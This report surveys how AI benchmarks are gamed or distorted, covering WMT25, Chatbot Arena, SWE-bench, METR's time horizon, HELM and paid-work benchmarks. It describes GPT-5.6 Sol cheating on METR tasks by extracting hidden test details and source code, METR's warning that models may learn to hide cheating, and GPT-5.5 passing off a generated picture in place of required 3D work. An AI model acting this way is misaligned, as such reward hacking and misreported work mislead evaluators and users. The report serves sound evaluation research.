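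Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first on AutoRank in all but one of the 16 language pairs that people later judged. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a larger version of one of the five metrics and from the same judging prompt run on a different language model. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports how it did with human annotators, who marked errors and then scored each passage out of 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall with the annotators. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the top AutoRank of 1.0 in every row of this table.

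| Language pair | Gemini's AutoRank (1 is best) | Human score, Gemini | Human score, Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 4.4 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| English to Czech | 3.4 | 88.7 | 87.1 |
| English to Japanese | 2.5 | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| English to Estonian | 2.5 | 78.8 | 70.3 |
| English to Icelandic | 1.8 | 77.6 | 63.2 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 5.8 | 60.6 | 3.2 |

Gemini was in the top statistical group for 14 of the 16 language pairs and Shy-hunyuan-MT for three. Still, Shy-hunyuan-MT was strong for its size, winning 10 pairs among the "constrained" systems, which have at most 20 billion parameters and use only public training data. Optimising for the metrics seems to have helped make it a good translator, but also to have made it look better than it was.

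Kocmi and colleagues say only that the mismatch "may be due" to the training signal, and the results for two language pairs support that caution. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian Arabic, and metrics that do not check for the target variety would miss this error in any system, tuned or not. For Maasai, the organisers used a single string-matching metric because nobody had established that the learned metrics work for that language. Shy-hunyuan-MT still ranked first on that metric but sixth with the human judges, so training on learned metrics cannot be a simple explanation of the drop.

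The human scores are noisy too. The correlation between annotators who rated the same passages was only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese. But other systems also dropped after human evaluation, and at least some of them had used metrics in training or selection. Together with Pombal's controlled experiments, this makes interference the most likely explanation for much of the gap.

AutoRank's average of five metrics gave little protection because a developer could raise several of them by optimising for one reward. The human ratings, which the organisers had announced would replace the automatic ranking, were a better safeguard.

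### Chat: from exam questions to public votes

Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU are a poor measure of how well a model handles open-ended requests. Chatbot Arena, which academic researchers launched in 2023, measures this by public vote. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Visitors write new requests every day, so there is no fixed list of questions to leak.

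The Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

The organisers find the model strengths that best fit the votes and convert them to a scale on which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64% of its contests. Because the method accounts for each opponent's strength, it can rank two models that have never been compared directly. It requires each model's contests to be an unbiased sample, the kind of request to stay the same, and a chain of contests to link every model to every other.

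Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested these conditions on records of 2 million contests among 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they disclose this. They began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in few contests.

#### Private variants and Llama 4

The study found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants on the Arena under false names and published only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 such variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate image leaderboard.

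Researchers entered the same Cohere model twice under different names to see how far luck alone could raise the best of several entries. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The gap was within the margin of error, so a developer could move up several places by entering a model twice and keeping the better result. Two versions of a larger model, tuned slightly differently, received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulated gains are harder to rely on because one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while another reports about 50 points from testing 20.

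Meta's variants preceded the release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Meta advertised that one of these models, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second on the Arena. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked far lower. The Arena's organisers said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they revised their policies.

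The organisers rejected much of the criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They called the simulation flawed, said that any developer could test unreleased models, and pointed out that they publish a rating only for the model a developer releases. The last point answers part of the objection, because luck in the earlier votes does not affect the published rating if that rating is based on votes cast after the developer has chosen a variant. The developer still benefits from choosing the variant that best suits Arena voters, which may not be the best one for other users.

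In August 2024 the organisers also introduced ratings that adjust statistically for the length and formatting of answers, and they later made these the default. Developers gain less from long, heavily formatted answers under these ratings, but they can still use private testing to find other habits that voters reward.

#### Unequal access to the votes and requests

Developers who run their own models receive every request that Arena visitors send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The shares differed partly because the Arena showed some models more often than others. On some days a Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of contests, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

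Old requests are useful to a developer because visitors repeat them. Of the requests made in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much this data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training data that came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests, using GPT-4o to judge their answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

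| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gain was specific to the Arena. Their evidence for a large gain on Arena-style requests is good, though they trained only one model per mixture and used an AI judge in place of voters. Their evidence that the gain was narrow is weaker, because a model could become much more helpful in conversation without scoring higher on MMLU. Human ratings of the three models on requests from outside the Arena would have been a better test of whether the training amounted to gaming.

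#### Retired models

A vote-based leaderboard like the Arena can go wrong even if every developer behaves well, because models are retired while the mix of requests changes. The Arena's organisers had cut the appearances of 205 of the 243 models to almost nothing, though they officially listed only 47 as retired. Over time, the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that left early keeps a rating it earned on a different mix of requests. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of the others.

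### Coding: from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 as a more realistic test of coding than short programming puzzles. Each task comes from a reported problem that programmers later fixed in one of 12 public Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to solve the problem. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and nothing else has broken.

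The programmers had written those tests to check their own fix, and many of the tests rejected other correct fixes. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed review under the name SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark became the standard coding score in announcements of new models.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details the task never mentioned. One task was to make a program recognise a type of annotation, but the tests failed any solution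 that lacked a function called "get_annotation". In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the task did not call for, and 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because models failed them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so the best score of 80.9% would leave only about three percentage points for improvement.

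#### Faulty tests and leaked answers

OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or official fixes, in some cases word for word. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but it does not show how many points the exposure added to their scores. Because the projects are public, it also does not show whether the exposure was deliberate.

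Faulty tests and leaked answers are separate problems, but here they made each other worse. When a test requires a function name that the task never mentions, a model that has seen the official fix has a large advantage, so the tasks with the worst faults had become partly a test of memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned an option that a later version of the software had introduced, and the tests required that option.

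#### The second replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI with longer tasks drawn from public and private projects. In its check, OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Other organisations were also using the benchmark, including the Center for AI Safety, which put it on its public dashboard, as *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes.

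OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after four and a half months, after auditing this benchmark as well. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents under human supervision then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026, the same week OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Because OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, an outside audit would be more credible.

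SWE-bench Pro relied less on widely copied material than its predecessor, but its tasks were still built automatically from the history of software projects. Those records consist of discussions and tests that programmers wrote for each other, and the tests often check one particular fix. The audit again found tests that were too strict and descriptions that left out requirements. It also found misleading descriptions, and tests so lax that incomplete work could pass.

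The scores suggest that models were passing many broken tasks. If 34.1% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 65.9%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed broken tasks worth at least 14 points. The engineers identified lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, which leaves about 5 points that lax tests cannot explain. Using the agents' lower counts instead leaves about 4 points. In those cases the model met requirements that the task had hidden or misstated. It may have inferred them from the surrounding code, guessed well, or seen the fix before, but the audit does not distinguish between these explanations.

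None of this shows that developers gamed SWE-bench Pro. Much of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% may be real progress, since a model cannot get that far on broken tasks alone. The case mainly supports auditing a replacement benchmark before recommending it. OpenAI had checked SWE-bench Pro for leaked answers in February, but it did not publish its audit of the tasks until July, even though faulty tasks had been half of its complaint about the old benchmark.

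### Task length: METR's time horizon

A percentage score has a ceiling, and it doesn't tell a non-specialist how large a job a system can do. METR instead measures progress in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is different from how long the model itself can run.

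METR first estimates how long each task takes a person, then has the model attempt the tasks and records its successes. It fits a curve to the results of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives exactly 50%. With h = 2 hours and b = 1, for example, a model would complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Models from different years can go on the same scale, and the scale has no upper limit.

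The tasks only go up to a certain length, though. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. If a model succeeds at most of the longest ones, its success rate never falls to half within the data, so the horizon has to be extrapolated. A few results on long tasks can then change the estimate a lot. Even for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR's estimated horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes had a range from 75 to 350 minutes, nearly a factor of five.

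In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. METR (2026) reports a higher rate of detected cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. For example, the model used an intermediate submission to extract information about one task's hidden tests, and on another task it recovered hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

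| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | None given; the estimate is far outside the reliable range |

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model finishes the job within the rules, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on it. This figure may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the work honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test, which is weak evidence that it could do the same job without the flaw.

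Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. It also biases the result if the model cheats more on tasks it finds hard, because the remaining attempts then skew toward easier tasks. The confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours reflects the lost data but cannot correct for that bias.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. The conclusion is reasonable but less independent than one based on METR's own measurement. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

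METR's post gives no sign that OpenAI trained the model to raise its time horizon. The cheating more likely comes from training that rewards a model whenever its code passes automatic tests, which would encourage any method of passing them. METR does not test that explanation. It notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so two laboratories could report different horizons for the same model even if they agreed on how to score cheating.

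Even the lowest estimate depends on METR finding the cheating, since any attempt it misses counts as an ordinary success. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, which partly reassured METR because open misbehaviour is easy to catch. METR warns that if later models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. A future model with less recorded cheating and a longer horizon could therefore be more capable and better behaved, or only better at hiding its cheating.

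## Replacing one score with many: the main proposals

Developers who compete on one headline score can neglect whatever it leaves out, and several groups have responded by measuring more. Stanford University's HELM added qualities other than accuracy. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard averaged several public benchmarks. Two research teams borrowed lists of mental abilities from psychology, while GDPval and the Remote Labor Index drew their tasks from paid work. Other evaluators enter AI systems in contests meant for people or run trials to see whether people work better with AI. Nearly all of these efforts still produced a single headline number, which the designers usually supplied themselves.

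### Several metrics: HELM

In 2022 most language benchmarks mainly reported accuracy. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) aimed to report seven metrics for each of 16 core scenarios. A scenario is a combination of task, subject area and language, such as answering questions about news in English.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the model is right |
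| Calibration | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right |
| Robustness | How accurate the model stays when the text contains changes such as typing errors |
| Fairness | How accurate it stays when, for example, the dialect changes |
| Bias | Whether its text treats social groups unevenly |
| Toxicity | How often it produces offensive text |
| Efficiency | How much time and computing it needs |

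Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric, on 30 models from 12 organisations. Before HELM, evaluators had tested the average model on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. HELM raised the figure to 96% and used the same prompts for every model. Using the same prompts may have mattered as much as the extra metrics, because a change of prompt could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%.

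The extra metrics added some information, but less than their number suggests, because accurate models were usually robust and fair as well. One exception was TNLG v2, a very large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. It came third on a set of questions about stories with 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the researchers altered the text. Such a drop would matter to a company whose customers make typing errors. Calibration was harder to predict from accuracy, since more accurate models were worse calibrated on one benchmark and better calibrated on another. The evaluation required $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of GPU time.

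A year later, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) cut the programme down in *HELM Lite*. They dropped robustness and fairness because both had correlated so closely with accuracy. They dropped calibration because many newer commercial models no longer provided the probabilities needed to measure it, and a search task because it was expensive to run. They added medicine, law and translation. They measured only capabilities and left safety to a separate benchmark.

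The reason for dropping robustness is weaker than it looks. Its strong correlation with accuracy across 30 models means that it rarely changes the ranking, but users need it for the rare model that breaks the pattern, as TNLG v2 did. The correlation also dates from HELM's first year, before developers had much reason to compete on HELM, and it could weaken if they trained for accuracy alone. The evaluators had no choice but to drop calibration, because they could measure it only as long as developers cooperated.

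From early on, HELM also ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over scenarios. Liang and colleagues chose this for HELM Lite because an average of unlike metrics has no clear meaning. Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) replaced it with a plain average in *HELM Capabilities* after finding that a model's win rate changes with the other models in the table and that tiny differences in score can reverse ranks. Their version has only five benchmarks, one each for knowledge, reasoning, following instructions, dialogue and mathematics.

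Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came first on that average with 0.679, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, mainly because of its mathematics score. Claude was best on knowledge and reasoning, and two other models were best on instructions and dialogue. Someone who read only the top row would have picked a model that led on at most one of the five abilities. The full results were a click away, but the designers had chosen to show the average first.

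According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have kept the software running since 1 June 2026 but add no new evaluations to the leaderboards, so HELM no longer covers new models. Someone has to pay to run and repair every part of a suite with many parts, and HELM's designers had begun removing some within about a year.

### An average of public benchmarks: the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released AI models, launched its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023. Anyone could submit an open model. Hugging Face ran every model on the same public benchmarks under the same conditions and ranked the models by their average score. The first version settled on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. Because a program marked the answers, the leaderboard could cover thousands of models, including many hobbyist models that no other evaluator would have tested.

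The questions were public, though, and a developer could raise the average by training on any of the six benchmarks. Hugging Face replaced all six in June 2024. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news report on the change, gives saturation and contamination as the reasons. The new set included a graduate-level science test, competition mathematics, an instruction-following test and MMLU-Pro. Some models moved up or down the ranking by as many as 59 places. The leader, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2 with 72 billion parameters, averaged 43.02 out of 100, and Meta's Llama 3 70B came second with 36.67.

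Some of the models that fell in the rankings had probably trained on the old questions, but the reshuffle cannot show which ones. The new benchmarks also tested different skills, so a model that was good at the old skills would have fallen too, even if it had never trained on the old questions. To separate the two causes, Hugging Face would have needed new questions of the same kind as the old ones, like those GSM1k provided for GSM8K.

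A fault in one of the new version's six benchmarks distorted the overall ranking, even though the other five were sound. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, a newsletter article, describes how the marking program had rejected correct mathematics answers that were in an unexpected format. In February 2025 Hugging Face marked 3,751 submissions again. The average mathematics score rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Averaged over six benchmarks, that rise is less than one point, so either some models gained far more than that or hundreds of models were almost tied.

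Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025. Its maintainers said that the tests were becoming obsolete as models changed, and that the ranking might encourage people to improve models in directions that no longer mattered. In the discussion on Hugging Face, one user complained that people who train their own models had lost the official figures to compare their models with.

Dominguez's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* describes Community Evals, which the company launched later. Each benchmark can now host its own leaderboard, which automatically collects results from the pages where people publish their models. This removes the overall average. It also makes the results depend more on whoever posts them, whereas the old leaderboard ran every test itself.

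### Profiles of mental abilities

HELM and Hugging Face mostly chose from existing benchmarks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a list of abilities and then looks for tests of each, as psychologists who study human intelligence do. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of mental abilities. Its ten abilities, each worth 10 points, come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together among people.

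| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The separate rows are much more useful than the total. A third of the 30-point rise came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Neither model could store new memories, which matters to anyone who wants an assistant to learn a job over several weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could mislead, since a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the separate scores alongside it. But they put the totals in their abstract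 and called each one an "AGI Score". *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging because it lets excellence in one ability hide the complete absence of another.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks in words and give examples, instead of fixing a set of questions. Testers can use the best test of each ability available at the time, and the developer has no complete list of questions to train on. Testers should also rephrase questions or write related ones to catch models trained on very similar material. But two testers can give the same model different scores, so a difference of a few points between models means little unless the same people tested both.

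Strength in one area can also disguise a weakness in another. Developers give models very long inputs to make up for their lack of long-term memory, or let them search the web when they can't recall facts reliably. Users may not mind if the answer is right, but a tester measuring memory has to decide whether to allow search, and that decision can change the profile of scores more than switching to a new model does.

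Google DeepMind's proposal avoids a total. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Their protocol has three steps:

1. Test the system on several private tasks for each faculty, in different formats, with an independent party checking both the tasks and the results.
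2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. Report, for each faculty, the percentage of those people whom the system outperforms.

A score of "better than 70% of adults" is easier to interpret than 7 points out of 10, and the scale means the same for every faculty. It is also expensive, because researchers must recruit and test a large sample of people for every new set of tasks. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that good tests are missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google announced a public competition to build such tests (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*). The profiles in the paper describe invented systems, so the framework is still only a plan for a measure.

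The two teams drew on the same field but produced different lists. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed and mathematics among their ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately, and they list attention and metacognition as faculties in their own right. It is also unclear whether either list suits AI, because researchers derived these abilities from studying people. People with a good memory for stories tend to have a good memory for pictures too, but AI systems may have quite different patterns of strengths. Burnell and colleagues also say that researchers still have to establish how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work.

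### Paid work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks released in autumn 2025 test practical work directly. One is OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and accountants, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those where most of the work is digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work.

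The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from finished jobs instead of a list of occupations. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 Upwork freelancers supplied 550 projects they had completed, and reviewers kept 240. The selection covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out physical work and anything that requires client contact.

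| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, designs, video, audio |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | Evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's |
| Best result at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
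| Best result in February 2026 | 74% | about 4% |
| Later result | None found | 15.8% in July 2026 |

The February figures come from *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Both benchmarks compare AI with professionals on paid digital work, yet the leading score on one was 70 points higher than on the other. Longer tasks and visual output probably explain much of the gap, but nobody could have predicted its size from either benchmark alone. The percentage of "economically valuable work" that AI can reportedly do therefore depends heavily on which tasks the designers collected.

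#### What experts reward in GDPval

For GDPval, an expert in the relevant occupation reads a request and ranks unlabelled pieces of work, which takes over an hour on average. For the published results, each model answered each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded each answer. If the experts judged every comparison separately, grading one model took about 2,000 hours. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. OpenAI also offers an automatic grader that agrees with the experts 66% of the time, but does not consider it a full substitute for them.

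Appearance affects these judgements. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result at launch and did particularly well on layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 a general prompt to check its files and look at the finished pages, along with some other technical help. The prompt removed black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDF files and raised its win rate by about five percentage points. Clients want documents without black squares, so this was a real improvement, but a smaller one than "five points closer to an expert" suggests. The graders may also have recognised some models by their style, even though the work was unlabelled.

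Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval tasks come with everything the worker needs, whereas office workers spend a good deal of time finding out what the job is. Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of that context and found that models did worse. About 5% of the tasks also assume a date that has now passed. One of these calls for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a newer model can look up what happened.

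#### Higher scores on the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index's main metric is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. It was 2.5% in October 2025. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%.

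These figures correspond to 38, 20 and 15 projects out of 240. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is about two and a half standard errors and probably real, but the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. The rise since launch also reflects changes in test conditions as well as better models. Brand and Burnham report that the original tests allowed one hour per project and provided little of the relevant software. The July tests allowed 24 hours and provided over 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticised each piece of work so that the first could revise it. The July results are a fairer measure of what a client could get today, but weak evidence that the models themselves became six times better.

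The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The team adjusted the judge until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier systems, which had succeeded on about 3% of projects. On newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. But it had learned to grade weak work, and stronger models produced work that looked good enough to pass a superficial check. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to make a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and draw the room from that model. It delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead, and its 3D model was crude and had no surface detail. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice, and AI agents are still bad at using 3D software. If developers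 trained models against such a judge, they would get more attractive pictures but possibly no better 3D models.

The results also cast doubt on METR's time horizon as a general measure. METR's method assumes that models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. On the Remote Labor Index, models' success rate did not fall as tasks took people longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The assumption seems to hold for coding but not for this mix of work.

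### Contests, workplaces and trials

Expert graders are expensive partly because a benchmark's designers have to find, train and pay them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) proposes evaluating AI in places where people already judge one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions, which the organisers had refined over decades. Epoch AI suggests trying the same with best-paper awards, law reviews and short-story competitions.

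An established contest has standards that people outside AI already trust and questions that no model has seen. However, an Olympiad has only six problems and takes place once a year, so it cannot reliably separate two strong models. A developer could also send fifty stories to fifty competitions and mention only the one that won, so organisers would have to limit entries and publish the failures. The judges of a short-story prize did not agree to read machine entries, and they may judge differently if they suspect one.

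Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards expected of colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and none met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's own composite index of benchmark scores. Epoch knows this work well, so its verdicts are probably well informed, but it is one small organisation, and another employer might reach different ones.

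All these methods judge what the AI produces, but a randomised trial can measure what happens to the people who use it. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools, mostly a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the two groups of tasks should have been about equally hard.

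The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. With AI they took 19% longer, yet afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval ran from about 2% to 39%), and it was measured with models that developers have long since replaced. The difference between what the programmers believed and what was measured is likely to be the more lasting result, and it is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

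A developer cannot improve the result of such a trial by having its model memorise questions, because the trial measures how long people take to do their own work. But trials take months, and newer models are usually out by the time they finish. Volunteers may also refuse to give up AI for half their tasks. If those who gain most from it refuse, the trial will underestimate the benefit.

### Costs, gaming and headline numbers

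The table below compares the kinds of measure. The entries on gaming are mostly inferences from how each measure works, but there is direct evidence for contamination of public benchmarks and for GPT-5.5's substitute picture.

| Kind of measure | What it adds | Main cost | How a developer could game it | Headline number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several metrics (HELM) | Faults that accuracy hides | Many runs, and data that developers may withhold | Tune only for the metrics in the summary ranking | Mean win rate, later a mean score |
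| Averaged public benchmarks (Open LLM Leaderboard) | Many skills and thousands of models | Computing time and repairs | Train on the public questions | Average score |
| Ability profile | A map of weaknesses | Human testers, or large samples of people | Practise the published types of task | A total, except in Google DeepMind's version |
| Paid work (GDPval, Remote Labor Index) | Tasks that clients pay for | Expert graders | Improve the appearance, or fake parts that graders rarely open | Share of tasks at a professional's level |
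| Contests for people | Standards that outsiders already trust | Few results, on the organisers' timetable | Enter many times and publicise the wins | A medal or prize |
| Randomised trial | The effect on people's work | Months of volunteers' time | Choose favourable tasks or participants | Percentage change in time |

The designers had usually reduced their scores to one main number before readers could. The Remote Labor Index has four metrics, including the money an AI system would have earned and the saving to the client, but its announcement leads with the automation rate. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* then presented that rate as a claim about freelance work in general, although the projects come from about a third of the categories on one platform. Burnell and colleagues are the main exception, since they propose ten percentages and no total.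 They have not yet published a profile of a real system, so nobody knows whether readers would average the ten.

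## Predicting how developers will respond to the new measures

Adding measures to a suite changes what developers do only if it changes which kind of work raises the published score most per dollar. A developer can spend money on a better model, which tends to raise many scores a little, or on tricks that raise a few scores a lot. Economists have studied similar choices for decades, mostly among workers and students, and in 2026 several research teams modeled AI leaderboards. Most of the results are theorems about simplified settings, and only some come with data.

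### When improvement is the cheaper way to a high score

An invented example, which comes from no published study, shows how the number of measures matters. A suite has m measures, and its headline score is their average. One unit of real improvement raises every measure by a points. One unit of gaming raises a single measure by b points. If both units cost the same, improvement raises the average by a and gaming raises it by b/m, so gaming pays better when

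b/m > a.

Suppose that, for the same effort, gaming a measure raises its score six times as much as improving the model does. With 12 measures, gaming one of them raises the average only half as much as improvement, which raises all 12, so developers gain more by improving the model. But suppose that one trick raises three of the measures at once, as longer answers might on three tests whose graders favour length. Gaming then raises the average 1.5 times as much as improvement does.

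| Measures in the suite | Measures that one trick raises | Rise in the average from one unit of gaming | Better investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6a | Gaming |
| 6 | 1 | a | Neither |
| 12 | 1 | 0.5a | Improvement |
| 12 | 3 | 1.5a | Gaming |
| 24 | 3 | 0.75a | Improvement |

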